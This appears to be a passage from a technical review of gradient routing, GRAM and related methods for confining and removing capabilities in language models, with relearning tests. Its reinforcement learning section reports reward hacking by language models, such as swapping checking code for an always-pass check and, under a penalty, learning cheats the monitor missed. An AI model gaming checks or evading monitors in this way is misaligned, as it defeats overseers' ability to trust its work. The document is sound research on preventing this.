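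The 2023 experiments did not prove that Adam was responsible. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compared Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Caples, who worked on the follow-up, says that a model trained with SGD has no special positions, because SGD favours no direction over another. Caples also guesses that special positions created by Adam would persist if training later switched to SGD. If so, a model's internal structure could depend on an optimizer used only earlier in training, and inspecting the graph and the latest training settings would not reveal this.

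### What structure implies about function

A missing path limits what a component can depend on, whatever the weights, but the connections don't determine which of the remaining dependencies training will produce. A separate module may do several jobs, share a job with its neighbours or do nothing important, and a sparse network may still use a large circuit for each decision. Claims about a module's function or a circuit's size therefore need tests on the trained weights, preferably with more than one kind of ablation, inputs that weren't used to find the component, and an ordinary network for comparison.

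Somani's freezing method suggests how a designer could keep the result of such a test valid through further training. Suppose a starting model cannot do a task on a set of test inputs when one component is removed. If later training changes only the weights inside that component, the rest of the model stays the same, so removing the component will still disable the task on those inputs. The designer would have to start with a model that has no other way to do the task, and the model might still have one that works on inputs outside the test set.

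## Training the model further to test whether separation lasts

An ablation shows what a network can do without a component at the time of the test. Later training may rebuild the missing function elsewhere in the network, whether by a developer fine-tuning the model or an attacker who has downloaded its weights. Researchers therefore train the ablated model further and measure how quickly the function returns. Much of this work concerns networks that keep a risky capability in a removable part.

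### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, describe a training method that controls which weights learn from which examples. A developer might label virology texts, let them update only one module, and delete that module before releasing the model. For each example, gradient routing multiplies the gradient that passes back along each connection by a chosen number α:

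routed gradient at v = Σ α₍ᵥ,ᵤ₎ × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v, summed over the nodes u that v feeds.

Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks learning along the corresponding connection. Gradient routing doesn't change the forward pass, so data still flow between the module and the rest of the network.

Routing alone does not prove that a capability is confined to the chosen weights, because the other weights may learn it from other examples. Cloud and colleagues demonstrate this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. When trained on only five of the ten digits, it could also encode the other five well.

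They separated the digits by routing 0–4 to one half of the encoding and 5–9 to the other, and by penalizing large values in the encoding. They then trained an extra decoder on each half. The decoder for the 5–9 half produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4, so it recovered little information about them. They call these decoders certificates, but they are probes, and a stronger one might recover more.

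Missing labels can also spread a capability. Suppose a skill requires an output of 1, and the network computes c + m, where c is a shared weight and m is the module's weight. Both start at 0. Every example of the skill updates m, but only the unlabelled ones update c. If a share u of the examples is unlabelled, c grows u times as fast as m, and learning stops at

c + m = 1, with c = u / (1 + u).

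With half the labels missing, c ends at ⅓, so a third of the skill survives when the developer deletes the module, even though the program masked every gradient correctly. Data filtering, which discards the labelled examples and trains on the rest, does worse in this example because the unlabelled examples train c to 1.

### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use gradient routing to make one language model serve users with different permissions. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each restricted subject to every feedforward layer. A layer then computes

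h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the shared part, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The labels on the training data determine which parts learn:

| Training batch | Active parts | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Shared weights and, with probability p_cr, one random module | All the active parts |
| Restricted subject | Shared weights and that subject's module | The module always, the shared weights with probability p_as |

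If both probabilities were zero, restricted data would never affect the shared weights, directly or through a module. GRAM also uses a separate optimizer for each part, which prevents momentum from leaking through a mask. Removing the modules would then leave a model trained only on general text, and the training record could establish the separation.

Roland and colleagues instead set p_as to 0.3 or 0.5 in their main experiments, so a third to a half of the restricted batches also train the shared weights. They do this because it makes the model better, and they measure the effect with a compute ratio:

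compute ratio = (baseline steps needed to reach this model's loss) / (baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss).

The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data. If it trained for 10,000 steps, and a GRAM model's loss on virology matches the baseline's loss at step 6,000, the compute ratio is 0.6. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the user may access and low for the others.

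On a collection of children's stories, raising p_as from 0 to 1 increased every ratio:

| p_as | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

At p_as = 1, brief retraining restored almost all of the removed capability. The architecture and modules were the same at both settings, so we can't tell from the list of modules how well they confine a topic.

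### GRAM compared with filtering and unlearning

In the main story experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 26 million parameters and gave four of the 48 story topics their own modules. They compared GRAM with data filtering, which trains a separate model for each set of permissions, and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text.

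| Method | General | Retained | Removed | Removed, after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came within 0.02 of filtering on every measure. Its ratio of 0.77 on the removed topic was close to the 0.78 scored by a model that had never seen the topic. Both scores are high because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens from other stories. The model unlearned with MaxEnt regained nearly all of the capability, so MaxEnt had mostly suppressed it rather than removing it.

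They then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again roughly matched filtering, and it took one training run instead of five. Brief retraining reversed most of MaxEnt's unlearning here too.

A simpler method did about as well at this scale. It trains a model on general text, freezes it, then trains a small LoRA adapter for each subject. (LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix.) When every label is correct, this method gives a stronger guarantee than GRAM, because removing the adapters leaves exactly the original model, which was never trained on the restricted data. GRAM's advantages are that several modules work well together and that it works better when labels are missing.

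Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data of models with 400 million parameters. The ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both filtering and adapters. On general text, the ratio was 0.96 with GRAM, slightly lower than the 0.99 with filtering.

GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed more of the restricted capability as the models grew. The evidence is weaker from 2 billion parameters up because there was only one run at each size. GRAM's result on retained virology at 5 billion was also unusually high. Roland and colleagues attribute this to changing how they combined gradients from small batches without adjusting how often the model saw restricted data.

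### Mislabelled data and absorption

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, study missing labels more closely. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves some attention heads and feedforward neurons for unwanted knowledge and treats three kinds of data differently:

- Examples labelled as unwanted update only the reserved weights.
- Examples labelled as safe pass through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest learns to work without them.
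- Unlabelled examples train everything.

Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the neurons' signals, which also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers. Shilov and colleagues compute every gradient normally, then discard the ones for the weights they want to protect. In their tests, their method removed more unwanted knowledge and did less damage to the rest of what the model knew.

They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, and hid some of the Spanish labels. To measure leakage, they estimated how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same Spanish loss as the remaining weights, then divided that by the number of unlabelled tokens. In one run, the remaining weights learned as much from 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.007. Data filtering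 has a leakage of 1 by definition.

In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. These figures measure learning from training data, so they can't be compared with leakage in bits.

Shilov and colleagues attribute the low leakage to absorption, meaning that once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled examples of the same kind mostly update those weights too. In their model, Spanish text did produce much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than English text. But absorption isn't guaranteed, and it might not happen for a capability that the labelled examples don't resemble.

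### How fast a removed capability returns

A relearning test needs a comparison, because any model can learn virology from enough virology texts. The best comparison is a model that never saw the subject. If the altered model relearns virology much faster than that model learns it, some of the capability was still there.

An early test of gradient routing shows how easily the choice of retraining data can distort the result. The researchers removed the virology weights from a model with 700 million parameters, then retrained it. In the discussion of the online post *Gradient Routing* (2024), a reader objected that they had restored general performance with 32 different texts but had tried to restore virology with only two, repeated ten times. The virology loss had stayed 0.18 nats above its original value, which corresponds to 20% higher perplexity (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm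 is natural). The researchers accepted the criticism and retrained on the ordinary training mixture instead, which left a gap of about 0.1 nats, or 11% higher perplexity.

For the dual-use and scaling experiments, Roland and colleagues retrained each model on 512 passages from a removed subject, about 0.5 million tokens in total. They went through these passages up to 200 times, stopped early if the loss on new text stopped improving, and reported the lowest loss. The sample was the same size for every model, so it became a much weaker test as the models and their training sets grew:

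| Model size | Original tokens per subject | Retraining sample, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.4 million | 22% |
| 800 million | 40 million | 1.3% |
| 5 billion | about 250 million | 0.2% |

Roland and colleagues found that larger models resisted retraining better, which they expected partly because of the shrinking share. They describe the test as modelling a limited adversary. They expect much more data or computation to allow partial recovery even from a model trained on filtered data.

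In a test with more retraining, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then retrained it on equal parts biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. They retrained two other kinds of model the same way: models trained on filtered data, and a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that corrupts a trained model's internal signals for unwanted text.

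| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |

Every model recovered completely. After selective gradient masking, recovery took 92 million tokens, about seven times as many as after RMU, but that is only two thirds of the amount of biology text in the original training set. An attacker who can collect that much text can undo any of these methods, including filtering. An attacker may not need to retrain the model, since Shilov and colleagues expect it to remain vulnerable to someone who supplies the missing facts in a prompt.

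Relearning speed can also hide differences in how much knowledge remains. In the earlier example, suppose each retraining step closes a tenth of the gap to the correct output. The model then needs 22 steps to reach 0.9 from c = 0, and about 18 from c = ⅓, where a third of the skill is still present. The early part of the curve shows this difference more clearly than the time to full recovery.

A generally weaker model may relearn more slowly, which can make removal look more robust than it is. Shilov and colleagues checked for this because their method makes training on general knowledge about 5% less efficient. They retrained models that had been partly trained on filtered data and whose general loss matched their own model's. Late in retraining, their model resisted relearning no better than the one trained without biology articles.

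*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains why a function can return even if the removed part stays off. Suppose a designer permanently blocks the directions in a layer that carry a feature. Let β be the weight that the original model gave the feature in its output, and let Pw be the part of the next layer's weights w that reads the remaining directions. Under simplifying assumptions, the first training step of size η restores

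η‖Pw‖²β

of the feature's effect. With η = 0.01 and ‖Pw‖² = 5, one step restores 5% of it. The blocked directions receive no gradient at all, so a developer who monitored only those directions would miss the bypass.

### Routing in reinforcement learning

Behaviours are harder to confine in reinforcement learning because the model's own actions determine what it trains on. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues tested whether routing could confine reward hacking using a monitor that catches only some of the hacks.

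The GRAFT method adds two adapters to a frozen language model. When the monitor flags an attempt as a hack, only the "forget" adapter learns from it. Other attempts train both adapters. Some extra training uses only the "retain" adapter so that it learns to work alone. The researchers remove the forget adapter at the end. In the standard version, the monitor doesn't affect the reward, so the model has no incentive to evade it.

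In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles and returned its answer and the code that checks it. The model could cheat in three ways, but the monitor detected only one of them, which was to replace the checking code with a check that always passes.

| Model | Attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for detected cheating | about 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one removed | about 22% |
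| GRAFT, forget adapter removed | 1.6% |

The penalty trained the model to cheat in a way the monitor missed. With GRAFT, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were active, and almost all of this cheating disappeared when the forget adapter was removed. The comparison without routing shows that removing an arbitrary adapter would not have been enough. When cheating was impossible, the final model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

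The 8B result probably depends on which kind of cheating the monitor catches. The model learned the detectable kind and training put little pressure on it to learn another, so undetectable cheating never became common. Ward and colleagues also tested SmolLM2-135M in six simple environments, and undetectable cheating continued in some of them. In those six environments, GRAFT left less cheating than any other method, but the model often did worse at the intended task than with a penalty.

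The largest model, Qwen3-32B, learned from recorded coding sessions instead of through reinforcement learning. Half the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered sessions cheated on about 30%. Zero in 99 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The experiment used one training run per method, and the differences between methods were unclear without the prompt.

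GRAFT failed when the model cheated on every prompt, as it did in one version of a sorting task, because training then had no honest answers to reward. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed. It is also unclear why routing suppresses undetected cheating. Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence of absorption, and in their exploratory tests the gradients separated less clearly between the adapters than Shilov and colleagues had reported.

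### Functions that move during fine-tuning

Most models have no designated module for a function, so researchers find the components responsible and then monitor, edit or freeze them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested whether those components stay the same. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on several tasks, searched for each task's circuit at successive steps, and measured how far it had moved:

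circuit distance = Σ |I(before) − I(after)|, summed over all connections.

Here, I measures how replacing the signal on one connection affects the output. Circuits moved in every task, even one that the model already did well. Attention components changed most and feedforward components least. Circuits for tasks that depend on stored facts rely more on feedforward layers, so they tended to move less than circuits for skills such as copying a pattern.

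Chen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only the 800 components that seemed most important for arithmetic beforehand. This worked better than training the whole model, but no better than choosing 800 at random. Choosing them from the circuit found after fine-tuning gave much better results. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to estimate the fine-tuned weights in advance, and finds that circuits based on the estimate match the final model better than those based on the current weights.

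In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) found more stability. They scored each weight by its importance for computer code, excluded weights that also mattered for general text, and set the highest-scoring of the remaining weights to zero. Removing 0.5% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B this way lowered its score on a coding test from 62.8% to zero. Removing the same number of other weights of similar size left the score at 59.8%.

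They then compared 21 pairs of models. In 18, the second model was a compressed copy of the first, with 4-bit weights or with 30% of the weights pruned. In the other three, both models started from the same point, but one was trained with full fine-tuning and the other with LoRA. Repeating the search on the second model recovered only 22% to 73% of the original region, compared with over 92% on average for an unchanged model. But removing the original region from the second model eliminated or nearly eliminated its coding ability in almost every pair.

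These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, because a region can remain necessary for a task while other components become important too. The changes were also mild, and none involved training the model to code without the region. The result supports continuing to ablate an old region after compression, but not assuming that the region still contains everything the task depends on. Removing the region from Llama-3.1-8B also cut a mathematics score from 81.5% to 18.0%, so the region was not exclusive to coding.

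### When to renew a certificate

How often a certificate needs renewal depends on what it covers:

| Evidence | What makes renewal necessary |
|---|---|
| No path between two parties' data | A new path, including one through normalisation, routing or quantization |
| Capacity limit from the number of possible signals | More possible signals, more uses or another channel |
| Bound on opaque serial depth | More layers, loops, longer texts or hidden signals fed back |
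| Proof about trained weights | A change to any weight the proof relies on, or inputs outside the stated set |
| Training record | Any further training, which needs its own record |
| Probe, ablation or relearning test | Any change to the weights or to the kind of input |

The first three rows are all-weights guarantees, so fine-tuning can break them only by changing the graph, which some methods do without making it obvious. Suppose two branches share a matrix whose cross-weights are zero, and LoRA adds the product of a column (b₁, b₂) and a row (a₁, a₂):

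| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| To A | w₁ + b₁a₁ | b₁a₂ |
| To B | b₂a₁ | w₂ + b₂a₂ |

With b₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 0.4, B's input now reaches A with a weight of 0.2. Developers often merge the adapter into the original matrix afterwards, which leaves the file's layout unchanged, so checking the layer sizes would not reveal the problem. The guarantee still holds only if the graph applies its mask after adding the adapter.

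A proof about a fixed set of weights can sometimes remain valid after fine-tuning. If the proof concerns branch A and only weights in an isolated branch B have changed, A still computes the same function, so matching hashes of A's weights are enough to keep the certificate.

Matching hashes show that a frozen part's weights have not changed, but its behavior can still change if it receives inputs from parts that are still learning. *GRIP* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, freezing the router's weights during unlearning did not keep its expert selections stable, because updates to experts in earlier layers changed its inputs. Any measurements of those selections taken before unlearning would have been out of date.

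Functional claims need new tests after every round of training, even when nobody is trying to undo the separation. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that harmless fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can restore knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback would strengthen or weaken the separation in GRAM. A relearning test on the pre-trained model therefore can't certify a chatbot that a company later makes from it. The company would have to repeat the test on the finished chatbot with the same budget, and compare the result with that of a filtered model that had been through the same later training.

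The certificate also has to state whether the developer deleted a module or only switched it off. In GRAM, gradually raising a module's multiplier from 0 to 1 restores its capability without retraining. On a company's own servers, the restriction is therefore only as secure as the control over that multiplier. A company that publishes the weights has to delete the module first. The relearning test then measures what an outsider would need to rebuild it.
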